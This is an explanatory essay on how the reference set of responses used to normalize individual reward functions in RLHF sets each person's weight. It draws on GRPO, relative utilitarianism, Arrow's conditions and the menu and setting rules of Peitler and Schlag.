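# Choosing the reference set of responses over which rewards are normalized

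## What a reference set is and how it sets each person's weight

Developers often train an AI system on the preferences of people who disagree. To find responses that suit the group, a developer can turn each person's preferences into numerical scores, called rewards, and add them up. The sum makes sense only if a point means the same for everyone, which the preference data doesn't guarantee. Developers commonly address this by normalizing the rewards, which means dividing each person's rewards by a measure of how widely they vary, so that nobody gains influence merely from using a larger scale.

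How widely a person's rewards vary depends on which alternatives one looks at. The reference set is that collection of alternatives, together with the probability or count attached to each. It may hold a few responses that the model has just generated, everything in a large dataset, or every outcome that could have occurred. The choice of reference set determines how much each person counts, so including an option that nobody would pick can change which of two others wins. Economists and philosophers worked on the same problem long before language models existed, under the name of interpersonal comparisons of utility, where utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome.

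### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually train language models on preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks into three steps. First, they start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, they show people a prompt (a user's question or request) with two responses, ask which is better, and use many such judgements to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response to any prompt a single number. Third, they have the language model generate, or "sample", responses to prompts, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

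The bridge from choices to numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If u(a) is a person's reward for response a, the model puts the probability that this person prefers a to b at

σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 10 gives odds of roughly 22,000 to 1.

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, and prove that optimizing for this user can leave real users with a much lower average utility than they could have had. The alternative is to keep a separate reward for each person, or for each group of like-minded people, and combine them afterwards. The combined result then depends on the units of each reward.

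### Why the rewards have no common unit

Suppose Ben gives response A a reward of 0 and response B a reward of 1. Adding 7 to both doesn't change his preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards.

The classical argument that Ben's rewards can also be stretched comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied preferences over lotteries, or chances of getting one outcome or another. Suppose Ben gives a third response, D, a reward of −3. He is then indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of B and a one-quarter chance of D, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. If we multiply all his rewards by 10 and add 7, A, B and D become 7, 17 and −23. The gamble is now worth 7, the same as A, and his ranking of all other gambles is unchanged too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability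 in Reward Learning* (2022) restates the general result that a shift combined with a stretch by any positive factor preserves preferences over lotteries, and that no other transformation does.

Even when comparisons are noisy, Ben's choices usually don't reveal the scale of his rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, doubling his rewards raises the predicted chance that he picks B over A from 73% to 88%. But the model usually also has a temperature parameter, which controls how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as making Ben a more careful judge. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the scale by hand because it "would otherwise be confounded with decision precision", and *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes its reward weights sum to one for the same reason.

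Gölz and colleagues instead assume that everyone has the same temperature. Enough repeated comparisons from one person then recover that person's utilities, including their scale, up to an added constant. But comparisons between people depend entirely on that assumption. Someone who chooses consistently is estimated to care a great deal, and someone who clicks through in a hurry to be nearly indifferent.

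Two people's utilities can't be compared without an assumption of that kind. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. From their utility functions alone, it is meaningless to claim that the difference in utility between Alice's options is twice that between Bob's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) opens with a 1957 remark by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who saw no "outside thing" that both people could measure to relate their units of utility.

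Adding raw rewards produces arbitrary results. If Ana gives option A a reward of 10 and option B a reward of 0, while Ben gives A 0 and B 1, then A has the higher total, 10 to 1. Ben's preferences are represented equally well by rewards of 0 and 100, but with those numbers B has the higher total, 100 to 10.

### The two normalizations and the weight formula

Range normalization rescales a person's rewards so that their worst alternative in the reference set gets 0 and their best gets 1. To do this, subtract the person's minimum reward from each of their rewards and divide by the range, which is the maximum minus the minimum. Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for the rule that normalizes everyone's rewards this way and adds the results.

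Variance normalization divides a person's rewards by their standard deviation over the reference set. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Making everyone's variance equal therefore also makes everyone's standard deviation equal, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note. Programmers who implement reinforcement learning also rescale single reward signals, but in Lambert's account they do it to keep training stable. Lambert uses "normalization" for scaling rewards to between 0 and 1, and "whitening" for giving them zero mean and unit variance.

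Write sᵢ for person i's spread over the reference set, either the range or the standard deviation. To compare responses a and b, take each person's normalized reward for a and subtract the one for b. Whatever constant the normalization subtracted cancels, and what remains, summed over people, is

Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)) / sᵢ.

If the sum is positive, a wins, and if it is negative, b wins. The sum therefore multiplies each person's raw difference by 1/sᵢ, which is that person's interpersonal weight. This weight is inversely proportional to the spread of the person's rewards, so if Ana's rewards spread over ten times as many points as Ben's, each of her points counts a tenth as much as one of his.

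This normalization removes the effect of the arbitrary scale and zero point of each person's rewards, so it no longer matters whether Ben's run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves this for the standard deviation. If we replace a reward R with cR + k, where c is positive, the mean μ becomes cμ + k and the standard deviation s becomes cs. In (R − μ)/s, the k drops out of the numerator and the c cancels between numerator and denominator. The same is true if we divide by the range instead.

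Normalization stipulates a common unit, and other units are possible. It does not measure how much Ana and Ben care. Caradonna and Raines show that relative utilitarianism and two of its best-known alternatives, the plain sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and a rule derived from John Nash's work, all amount to adding utilities in a common unit, but use different units.

The formula divides by zero for a person with no spread. This is harmless, because someone indifferent among all the alternatives has no stake in the outcome. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give such a person 0 for every alternative. A nearly indifferent person is more of a problem, because a spread of 0.001 yields a weight of 1,000. If that spread is mostly noise from the reward model, the noise is multiplied by 1,000 too.

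### One example: Ana and Ben

Ana gives A a reward of 10 and B a reward of 0. Ben gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. Now consider two further options. Ana gives D a reward of 5 and Ben gives it −3. Ana gives E a reward of −30 and Ben gives it 0.5. Range normalization produces these totals:

| Reference set | Ana's range | Ben's range | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
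| A, B, D | 10 | 4 | 1.75 | 1 |
| A, B, E | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| A, B, D, E | 40 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Ana's and Ben's opinions of A and B stay the same throughout, but the result changes with the other responses in the set. With only A and B in the set, they tie. Adding D stretches Ben's range from 1 to 4, which cuts his weight to a quarter of what it was, and A wins 1.75 to 1. Adding E instead stretches Ana's range from 10 to 40, which cuts her weight to a quarter, and B wins by the same margin. With both D and E in the set, the two cuts offset each other and A and B tie again.

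Nobody would choose D or E either, because Ana and Ben both prefer A to D and B to E. Economists call such options "dominated". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with identifying this weakness in 1951, when he observed that scaling everyone from 0 to 1 makes the result sensitive to adding or deleting dominated alternatives.

It seems odd at first that Ben loses three quarters of his influence over the choice between A and B because he dreads D. One defence is that the one-point difference between A and B is small relative to Ben's range of 4, while for Ana the same choice spans her whole range, from her best outcome to her worst. On this view, the smaller set hid how little the choice between A and B matters to Ben by his own standards.

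A reference set with only two options hides how much each person has at stake. Each person's range equals the gap between their rewards for the two options, so any two people who disagree tie at 1 against 1 after normalization, whether a person's original gap was 10 points or a thousandth of a point. Dividing by the standard deviation also produces a tie. Normalized rewards can show that one person has more at stake only if the set includes a third option. A developer who keeps the set as small as possible is therefore making the strong assumption that everyone in the disagreement cares equally.

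The dispute is therefore about which alternatives belong in the set, and a rule that leaves this choice to whoever runs the calculation is open to abuse. Peitler and Schlag make this objection to an earlier proposal that takes the relevant set from outside the theory. Without further restrictions, they argue, a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing the set to suit it. In the example, someone who wants B to win only has to add an option that Ana detests. The lower she scores that option, the less weight she gets, with no minimum.

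Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, distinguishes two ways in which D can matter. The options available in a decision form its menu. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), Arrow's condition, requires that the collective ranking of a menu not depend on anyone's preferences about options outside it. Menu independence requires that adding or removing an available option not change the collective ranking of the others. Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on both conditions, though Peitler and Schlag point out that he assumed menu independence only implicitly.

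If the reference set is the menu, removing D from the menu turns A's win into a tie, so menu independence fails. If D is unavailable but stays in the reference set, Ben's opinion of D decides between A and B, so IIA fails. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives a short example of the IIA failure. One person's normalized utilities for three alternatives are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first alternative beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person comes to think much worse of the third alternative, rescaling raises their utility for the second to 1/2. The second alternative then wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank those two as before.

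IIA also has a pairwise form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* defines it as the requirement that the collective comparison of two alternatives depend only on individual preferences between them. This form is stronger than the menu version. According to Peitler and Schlag, it follows from the menu version only if menu independence also holds.

### How often an alternative comes up

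The range depends only on which options are in the set, while the standard deviation also depends on how much of the set each option makes up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore say that their method is incomplete without a measure, which assigns a weight to each option. So the reference set has to include probabilities or counts.

Suppose a model generates D with probability p and otherwise generates A or B with equal probability. Ben's variance is then 0.25 + 12p − 12.25p². Ana's is 25(1 − p), because her reward for D equals her average reward.

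| Probability of D | Ben's standard deviation | Ana's standard deviation | One Ben point in Ana points, by standard deviation | The same, by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 4.97 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 4.74 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| One third | 1.70 | 4.08 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Ben's range rises from 1 to 4 if D has any chance of appearing, however small. His standard deviation rises gradually, from 0.5 without D to 0.61 when D makes up 1% of the set and 1.15 when it makes up 10%. Because A and B start exactly tied, even the small increase at 1% makes A win. If A had started somewhat behind B, adding a rare D would not have changed the result under variance normalization, but might still have changed it under range normalization.

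Two things limit this advantage. First, the standard deviation squares distances, so a rare alternative has little effect on it only if its reward is not too extreme. If Ben's reward for D were −30 instead of −3, a 1% chance of D would raise his standard deviation from 0.5 to about 3.1 and cut his weight to about a sixth. Second, a developer usually measures the spread on a finite sample. If each of 64 responses has a 1% chance of being D, then D appears at least once in about 47% of samples, so Ben's range is 4 in nearly half of them and 1 in the rest, by chance. A single D also raises his standard deviation, and by more in smaller samples, to about 0.66 in a sample of 64 and about 1.25 in a sample of 8.

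### Where developers and theorists get the set

One source is the batch of responses that the model has just produced for a single prompt. This is how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works, the method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model generates a group of responses, 64 in their experiments, and a reward model scores them. The training signal for response j in a group of n, its "advantage", is

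Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The group mean replaces a separate network, about as large as the model itself, that an older method needed to estimate how good a typical response would be. The formula is still current: *ReMaRL* (2026) uses it for a different type of language model, with a small constant added to the denominator to keep the division stable.

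When there is only one reward, dividing by the standard deviation cannot change how responses in a group rank, but it does change how strongly each prompt affects the model's training. If correctness earns 1 and one response in eight is correct, that response gets an advantage of about 2.65; if four in eight are correct, each of the four gets 1. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little, and discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Omitting it weakens the signal from hard questions on which only one attempt succeeded, and those may be worth learning from. The division weights prompts in the same way that the weight formula weights people. When several people's rewards are each divided by their own standard deviation and then added, the division also sets each person's weight, and the reference set is the group of responses generated by the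 model being trained.

The reference set can also come from the whole collection of prompts. The developer then computes one spread per person across many prompts (a broad normalization, where GRPO's is narrow), so someone can have much at stake in one prompt and little in the next. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for groups of users, which keeps GRPO's formula but takes the mean and standard deviation from all the rewards recorded so far for a user's preference group.

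Theorists have also proposed including hypothetical outcomes in the reference set, even ones that nobody can currently bring about. One of the two rules that Peitler and Schlag derive takes each person's range over all possible alternatives in a given setting. For the related problem of weighing moral theories against each other, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested using all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that an option's value can depend on what else is available, so it may have no single value to use. A set this large does not change with the menu, but its extremes determine everyone's weight under range normalization. Ana's influence over A and B would depend on her score for the worst outcome in the set, and few preference datasets contain comparisons that far from ordinary responses.

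## Relative utilitarianism: the range over available options or over all possible ones

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each member of a group ranks lotteries in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern described, the group's own ranking follows the same rules, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility for any option is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so a group could give one member a thousand times the weight of another and still meet these conditions. Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights by scaling every member's utilities to a range of 1. Economists have derived this rule from more basic conditions, but their derivations differ on whether the range should cover the options available in the decision or every option that could arise.

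### Why strength of preference depends on other options

The best-known derivation starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, satisfying IIA and preventing any single person from dictating the result. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, let people rank lotteries as well as options, weaken Arrow's conditions, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker versions. Their main change is to drop the part of IIA that stops the collective ranking from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another.

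Letting people rank lotteries does not by itself remove the impossibility. Paul Samuelson conjectured this in 1967, and according to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Kalai and Schmeidler later proved it for four or more alternatives. With only two options, x and y, we can't tell how strongly someone prefers x from how they rank lotteries, because anyone who prefers x will prefer the lottery that gives x the higher chance.

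Suppose Carla prefers x to y, Dev prefers y to x, and both like a third option, w, least. Carla would accept up to a 40% risk of w to get x instead of y, while Dev would accept at most a 1% risk of w to get y instead of x. If w scores 0 and each person's favourite scores 1, Carla gives y a score of 0.6 and Dev gives x a score of 0.99. Option x wins by 1.99 to 1.6 because Carla would risk more to get x than Dev would to get y.

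The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens's paper opens with a quoted passage that makes this point in general terms. If comparisons between people must come from their preferences alone, the claim that Carla prefers x to y more strongly than Dev prefers y to x must rest on how each compares x and y with other options. IIA excludes that information, so a rule that uses strength of preference must violate IIA.

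The argument depends on preferences being the only evidence. If Carla and Dev had the same temperature, as Gölz and colleagues assume, their repeated choices between x and y would be enough to compare how much they care. The calculation also assumes that the distance from w to their favourite is the same for both, which their choices neither support nor contradict.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of how much information pairwise IIA discards. One person assigns utilities 1, 0 and α to options f, g and h, and another assigns 0, 1 and α. For every α strictly between 0 and 1, the first person ranks f above h above g, and the second ranks g above h above f. Pairwise IIA therefore requires the same collective ranking at α = 0.01, where h is nearly as bad as each person's worst option, and at α = 0.99, where h is nearly as good as each person's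 best. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so h comes last when α is below one half and first when it is above.

Dhillon and Mertens keep IIA only for what they call redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if some single lottery over the others is exactly as good for everybody. In Brandl's example, a lottery that yields f with probability p and g otherwise is worth p to one person and 1 − p to the other, so it can match h for both of them only at α = 0.5. At any other value of α, h is not redundant, and the collective ranking may depend on it.

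This derivation takes the range over a fixed, large set. Dhillon and Mertens assume that the set is "sufficiently encompassing" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*) to include each person's best and worst alternatives in the universal set. Peitler and Schlag point out that the derivation implicitly assumes menu independence and gives no answer when some people have identical or exactly opposed preferences.

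### Two conditions in Arrow's theorem

Peitler and Schlag separate IIA from menu independence by describing each decision with a menu S and everyone's preferences R over all possible options A, available or not. IIA applies when the menu stays fixed and people change their preferences over options outside it, while menu independence applies when options drop out of the menu and preferences stay the same.

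Either condition alone leaves a planner with useful information, but together they leave almost none. Under menu independence, the planner can shrink the menu to x and y without changing how they rank, and IIA then rules out everything except which of the two each person prefers. The obvious way to use that information is a majority vote, which can produce a cycle. If three people rank three options, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

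Peitler and Schlag replace Arrow's other conditions with stronger ones. Rationality requires the collective ranking of lotteries to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Strong Pareto requires that if everyone finds x at least as good as y, the group does too, and that if someone also strictly prefers x, so does the group. Anonymity requires that swapping two people's preferences leave the collective ranking unchanged. No rule satisfies these three conditions together with IIA and menu independence.

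Their case against IIA is an example from Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y cures, and under x that child dies a long and terrifying death. Nearly everyone would choose y, but under IIA the planner may use only the children's preferences between x and y, which favour x by four to one. Pearce traces the condition to the influence of logical positivism on economics and calls imposing it on ethical judgements an unfortunate idea.

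To bring in the missing information, Peitler and Schlag add four options that are possible but not available. In each of them, one of the four healthy children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. Suppose losing a toy lowers a child's utility by a thousandth of the gap between dying and having all the toys, and no option is better for the fifth child than y. If the range covers all six options, x scores 4 and y scores 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996, so the planner chooses y. If it covers only x and y, x scores 4 and y scores 1, so the planner chooses x.

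The example strongly supports the claim that a planner needs to look beyond the available options, but it is weaker support for range normalization in particular. Readers already believe that death is about equally bad for every child, and the four added options give every child roughly the same worst outcome, so the normalized numbers match that belief. If one child's worst possible outcome were far milder than death, range normalization would still stretch that child's scale to the same length as everyone else's.

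Peitler and Schlag discuss menu independence using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the basket may prefer taking nothing to taking the apple, but prefer taking the apple if there is a second one beside it. The menu changes what taking the apple means. A defender of menu independence could answer that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options and should have different names. That answer preserves the condition but makes it apply to fewer and fewer pairs of menus.

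### The two theorems

Peitler and Schlag weaken one condition at a time, using the concept of comparability in both cases. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over the set is exactly as good as the option. The lottery can differ from person to person, so comparability is easier to satisfy than redundancy. In Brandl's example, h is comparable to f and g at every α between 0 and 1, although it is redundant only at 0.5. Lotteries over a set can produce any utility between those of a person's worst and best options in it, so an option is comparable exactly when its utility lies within everyone's range.

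Suppose there are n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options. The first result keeps IIA and weakens menu independence, so that removing an option from the menu must leave the ranking of the others unchanged only if the removed option is comparable to those that remain. Together with rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity, these conditions hold for exactly one rule, which ranks each available option a by

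Σᵢ uᵢˢ(a),

where uᵢˢ is person i's utility normalized to run from 0 to 1 over the menu S. Peitler and Schlag call this menu-contingent utilitarianism, or for short, the menu rule.

The other theorem keeps menu independence and weakens IIA. People's opinions of unavailable options must now be irrelevant only if those options are comparable to the rest, both before and after anyone changes their mind. Again exactly one rule survives, which ranks options by

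Σᵢ uᵢᴬ(a),

with each person's range taken over all possible options A. This is setting-contingent utilitarianism, or the setting rule, and it is the same rule that Dhillon and Mertens derived.

The reversal in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* shows how the two rules differ. One person's utilities for three options change from 1, 0 and 0 to 1, 1/2 and 0, while the other's stay at 1/3, 1 and 0. If only the first two options are available, the setting rule switches from the first to the second, while the menu rule gives a tie at 1 to 1 both times. The weakened IIA permits the switch because the third option is worse for the second person than anything on the menu and so is not comparable. If all three options are available, the menu rule also switches, and removing the third option from the menu produces a tie again.

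The impossibility also follows from the theorems. A rule that satisfied both original conditions would also satisfy both weakened ones, so it would have to be both the menu rule and the setting rule. But those two rules disagree in some cases, such as the kindergarten.

### Where the equal weights come from

The proof for the menu rule begins with Harsanyi's theorem: the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with unknown weights. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag use polar alternatives. A polar alternative is the best option on the menu for one person and the worst for everyone else. With three people, a menu consisting only of polar alternatives gives these normalized utilities:

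| | Option e | Option f | Option g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the group ranked e at least as high as f. If persons 1 and 2 swap preferences, anonymity requires the group to still rank e at least as high as f. But e now helps person 2 and f helps person 1, the reverse of before. If the names of options don't matter either, the group must also have ranked f at least as high as e in the original table, so it is indifferent between them. Peitler and Schlag derive the irrelevance of names for these menus from their other conditions, by adding copies of the options and then removing the originals.

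The group's utility for e equals person 1's weight, because everyone else scores e at 0. Likewise, its utility for f equals person 2's weight, and its utility for g equals person 3's. The group's indifference among the three options therefore makes the three weights equal. The tie between Ana and Ben over A and B is the two-person case of this argument.

An ordinary menu contains no polar alternatives, so Peitler and Schlag add some, chosen so that each person's best and worst scores match those on the original menu. Every added option then lies within each person's range on the original menu, and every original option lies within each person's range on the added ones. By the weakened menu independence, the equal weights therefore also apply to the original menu, and the planner can remove the added options. IIA extends the result to cases in which no polar alternatives exist, since opinions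 about unavailable options cannot matter.

The equal weights come from anonymity, and the range comes from the definition of comparability. That definition assumes that an option inside everyone's range has no influence, so only each person's extremes can determine the scale. Accepting comparability as the test of relevance therefore comes close to accepting range normalization. Variance normalization fails both weakened conditions, because an extra option near someone's average lowers their standard deviation and raises their weight. Peitler and Schlag show that redundancy would be too weak a test for their purposes. If it replaces comparability in either theorem, other rules also satisfy the conditions, including one that takes its weights from the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's normalized utility plus one. Dhillon and Mertens use the weaker test, but they need a more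 technical continuity condition and a much harder proof.

The number of possible options matters because n people can have n different favourites and n different worst options. If there are only 2n options, each may be the sole best or sole worst for somebody. In that case, no option is comparable to the rest, and the weakened conditions never apply. Peitler and Schlag prove that with 2n options or fewer, other rules also satisfy their conditions. One such rule sometimes weights people by the sum of their normalized utilities over the menu, which favours people who like most of the options on it. The theorems hold with 2n + 4 or more options, and the paper does not settle the three cases in between. For 100 people, the theorems hold with 204 or more possible options, though the menu itself can be much smaller.

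### Student and adult prices

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the setting rule with a monopolist that sells to students and adults. At price p, students buy 2,000 − 50p units in total and adults buy 7,000 − 100p, and production costs nothing. If the firm may charge each group its own price, it charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law requires a single price, it charges everyone $30. A policymaker has to decide whether separate prices or a single price is better for consumers.

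The usual measure is consumer surplus, the value buyers place on their purchases minus what they pay. To normalize it, Peitler and Schlag treat every price at or above cost as possible. The best case for each group is then a price of zero, which would give students a surplus of $40,000 and adults $245,000. The worst case is a price so high that nobody buys.

| | Students | Adults | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
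| Surplus, separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Surplus, single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| Normalized, separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Normalized, single price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Total surplus is higher with a single price. After normalization, separate prices rank higher if the groups are equally large, because students lose three quarters of their surplus under a single price while adults gain less than a third. This result depends on group size, which total surplus does not account for. If students make up less than about 29% of consumers, the setting rule also ranks a single price higher.

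Defenders of total surplus argue that the adults who gain could compensate the students who lose. In this example, a payment of between $7,500 and $18,750 would leave both groups better off with a single price. Governments seldom arrange such payments, and without them the sum of surpluses is a judgement about whose gains count for more. Peitler and Schlag prove that this judgement depends on the arbitrary choice of whether money or the product serves as the unit of account. If the payments were made, the setting rule would also favour a single price, since everyone would prefer it.

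The menu rule would settle the same decision by majority vote, since with two options each person contributes a full point to one side. Separate prices would win if students were in the majority. A planner who uses the menu rule for a series of yes-or-no decisions can therefore end up choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, as can happen with majority voting. Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting rule for public policy partly because of these cycles, since policymakers often face such decisions one after another.

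They recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where a fair division of the gains should ignore deals that someone would never accept. The menu contains only options that are at least as good for everyone as no agreement. Each person's range then runs from no agreement to the best deal the others would also accept, so a buyer's strong dislike of a price that would never be agreed can't change the outcome. They also recommend the rule when a planner knows nothing about preferences outside the menu, or when the setting puts no natural limits on how good or bad things could get.

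### Sampled responses or all possible responses

Peitler and Schlag's theorems describe a choice that developers of language models face, although Peitler and Schlag don't discuss such models. Suppose a system generates 64 responses to a prompt, scores each response with a separate reward model for each person, and has to pick one. If the 64 responses are the menu, the menu rule takes each person's range over those responses, and the setting rule takes it over every response the system could have given.

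The menu rule needs no scores for responses that the model didn't generate. Its weights depend on the drawn responses only through each person's highest and lowest scores, so a new response that changes neither for anyone cannot alter the ranking of the others. If a person's scores are all different and the responses are independent draws, a 65th response is a new best or worst for that person with probability 2/65, or about 3%. For a ninth response added to a group of 8, the probability is 2/9, or about 22%.

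Under the setting rule, each person's weight is fixed before the model generates anything, so a new draw doesn't change it. A model can write enough different texts to meet the condition of at least 2n + 4 options. But the developer has to know how good and how bad the model's responses could be for each person, which requires reward models to score responses unlike any that people judged. If a reward model puts a person's worst possible response twice as far below the best as it should, that person counts for half as much in every comparison, including those where the reward model is accurate.

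A system that picks one of 64 finished responses has a menu of 64, but during training the developer uses the sampled responses to adjust a model that could later produce any text. The menu in training is therefore arguably the set of all possible responses, in which case S equals A and the two rules coincide. The sampled group would then be only an estimate of that larger set, and a poor one at the extremes, which determine the range. On that reading, neither theorem supports normalizing over the sample.

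### Dominated options and the Pareto frontier

Dominated options can change people's weights under both rules, the defect for which Arrow called normalization from 0 to 1 "extremely unsatisfactory". *Quantifying Inefficiency* removes it by taking each person's range over the Pareto frontier alone. The frontier consists of the options and lotteries that nothing else dominates, meaning that no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The welfare of option a is

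(1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ),

where Mᵢ and mᵢ are person i's highest and lowest utilities on the frontier. Adding or removing dominated options then has no effect on how the others compare.

The paper derives this formula from six conditions, including a modified IIA. Under this condition, removing options must leave the differences between the others unchanged, provided that the removal doesn't change how good each person's best option and worst undominated option are. If the proviso instead uses each person's worst option, dominated or not, the same reasoning leads to relative utilitarianism. The two rules therefore differ only in whether a dominated option can set the bottom of someone's scale.

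The paper notes, in favour of excluding dominated options, that a planner no longer has to include catastrophes such as everyone's death merely to anchor the scale. Only options that could be the best for some choice of weights affect the normalization. But a dominated option can also carry information that the decision needs. Suppose the only unavailable option in the kindergarten is one in which all five children die. Both x and y dominate it. If it is included, losing the toy lowers each healthy child's score by only a thousandth of their range, and y wins by 4.996 to 4. Frontier normalization discards it, and x wins by 4 to 1. Frontier normalization therefore counts a child's fear of dying only if that death would benefit someone else. It keeps the four options that Peitler and Schlag used because in each of them one child dies while all the others get everything they want.

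Frontier normalization is also sensitive to small errors near the boundary. In the example of Ana and Ben, it ignores option E because they both prefer B to E, and this leaves A and B tied. If Ben's reward for E were 1.01 instead of 0.5, he would slightly prefer E to B, and E would join the frontier. Ana's range would increase from 10 to 40, and B would beat A by about 1.74 to 1. At 0.99, E would stay off the frontier, and a reward model can easily be wrong by the few hundredths of a point between 0.99 and 1.01.

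The frontier excludes fewer responses as the number of people grows. If ten people's rankings of 64 responses are unrelated, all ten prefer one given response to another with probability 1 in 1,024. At most about 6% of the responses then have a single rival that everybody prefers, although lotteries between responses dominate some of the others. People's rankings are usually related, and the filter works best on responses that everyone considers bad, such as garbled text. It gives no protection against a response that one person loves and another detests.

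*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* shows that the problem disappears if each person sorts options into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. Adding up approvals then satisfies Pareto, anonymity and IIA. IIA holds because a third option cannot stretch a scale that has only two values. The paper also proves that, for von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, this is the only case in which all these conditions can hold together. A developer could therefore stop worrying about the reference set by reducing every reward to a yes or a no, but would lose all the information the rewards contained about strength of preference.

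### Who decides what is possible

The economist Yves Sprumont proposed in 2019 to let the collective ranking depend on a reference set of relevant outcomes. His problem was harder than Harsanyi's because people disagree about probabilities as well as about what they want. Peitler and Schlag criticize his proposal for letting a planner handpick the set. Treating the set as the menu wouldn't help, because the set contains outcomes, whereas the planner in Sprumont's theory chooses between acts whose outcomes are uncertain.

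Their remedy is to permit only the two extremes, the menu or everything possible. This prevents a planner from adding one convenient option to an otherwise ordinary set, but the planner may still have some influence because the set of possible options A is also given from outside. In the pricing example, A contains every price from zero upwards, though no monopolist would sell for nothing. If the policymaker excludes prices below $20 as too unrealistic, the students' best case falls from $40,000 to $10,000 and the adults' from $245,000 to $125,000. Separate prices then win whenever students make up more than about 17% of consumers, instead of 29%. If students make up 20%, the policymaker could get either answer by choosing the lowest price that counts as realistic.

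Under the menu rule, whoever sets the menu can still lower Ana's weight by adding an option she detests. The setting rule prevents this as long as the option was already among the possible ones. A planner may also choose between the two rules, and Peitler and Schlag offer only their judgement on which to use. They say that fairness in bargaining is relative to what the parties can achieve, while public policy calls for a view of the whole setting. A developer combining several people's rewards could plausibly describe the task as either bargaining or public policy.

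## Variance normalization: one decision at a time or across all decisions

Under range normalization, one extreme option can determine a person's weight in every comparison. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that dividing by the standard deviation instead is the best way to give everyone equal influence. They also ask whether to compute the spread separately for each decision or once across all possible decisions. This choice can change a result even when the range and the standard deviation agree.

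### Moral theories in place of people

The paper mostly discusses moral theories, and treats comparisons between people as the same formal problem. Someone who is unsure which theory is correct can give each one a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory also gives every option a score, called its choiceworthiness, for how strong the reasons to choose it are if the theory is true. A popular proposal is to choose the option a with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

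Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ(a),

where pᵢ is the credence in theory i and cᵢ(a) is the theory's score for a. If we read pᵢ as the share of people who have reward function cᵢ, this is a sum of rewards, and it has the same problem: the unit of each cᵢ is arbitrary.

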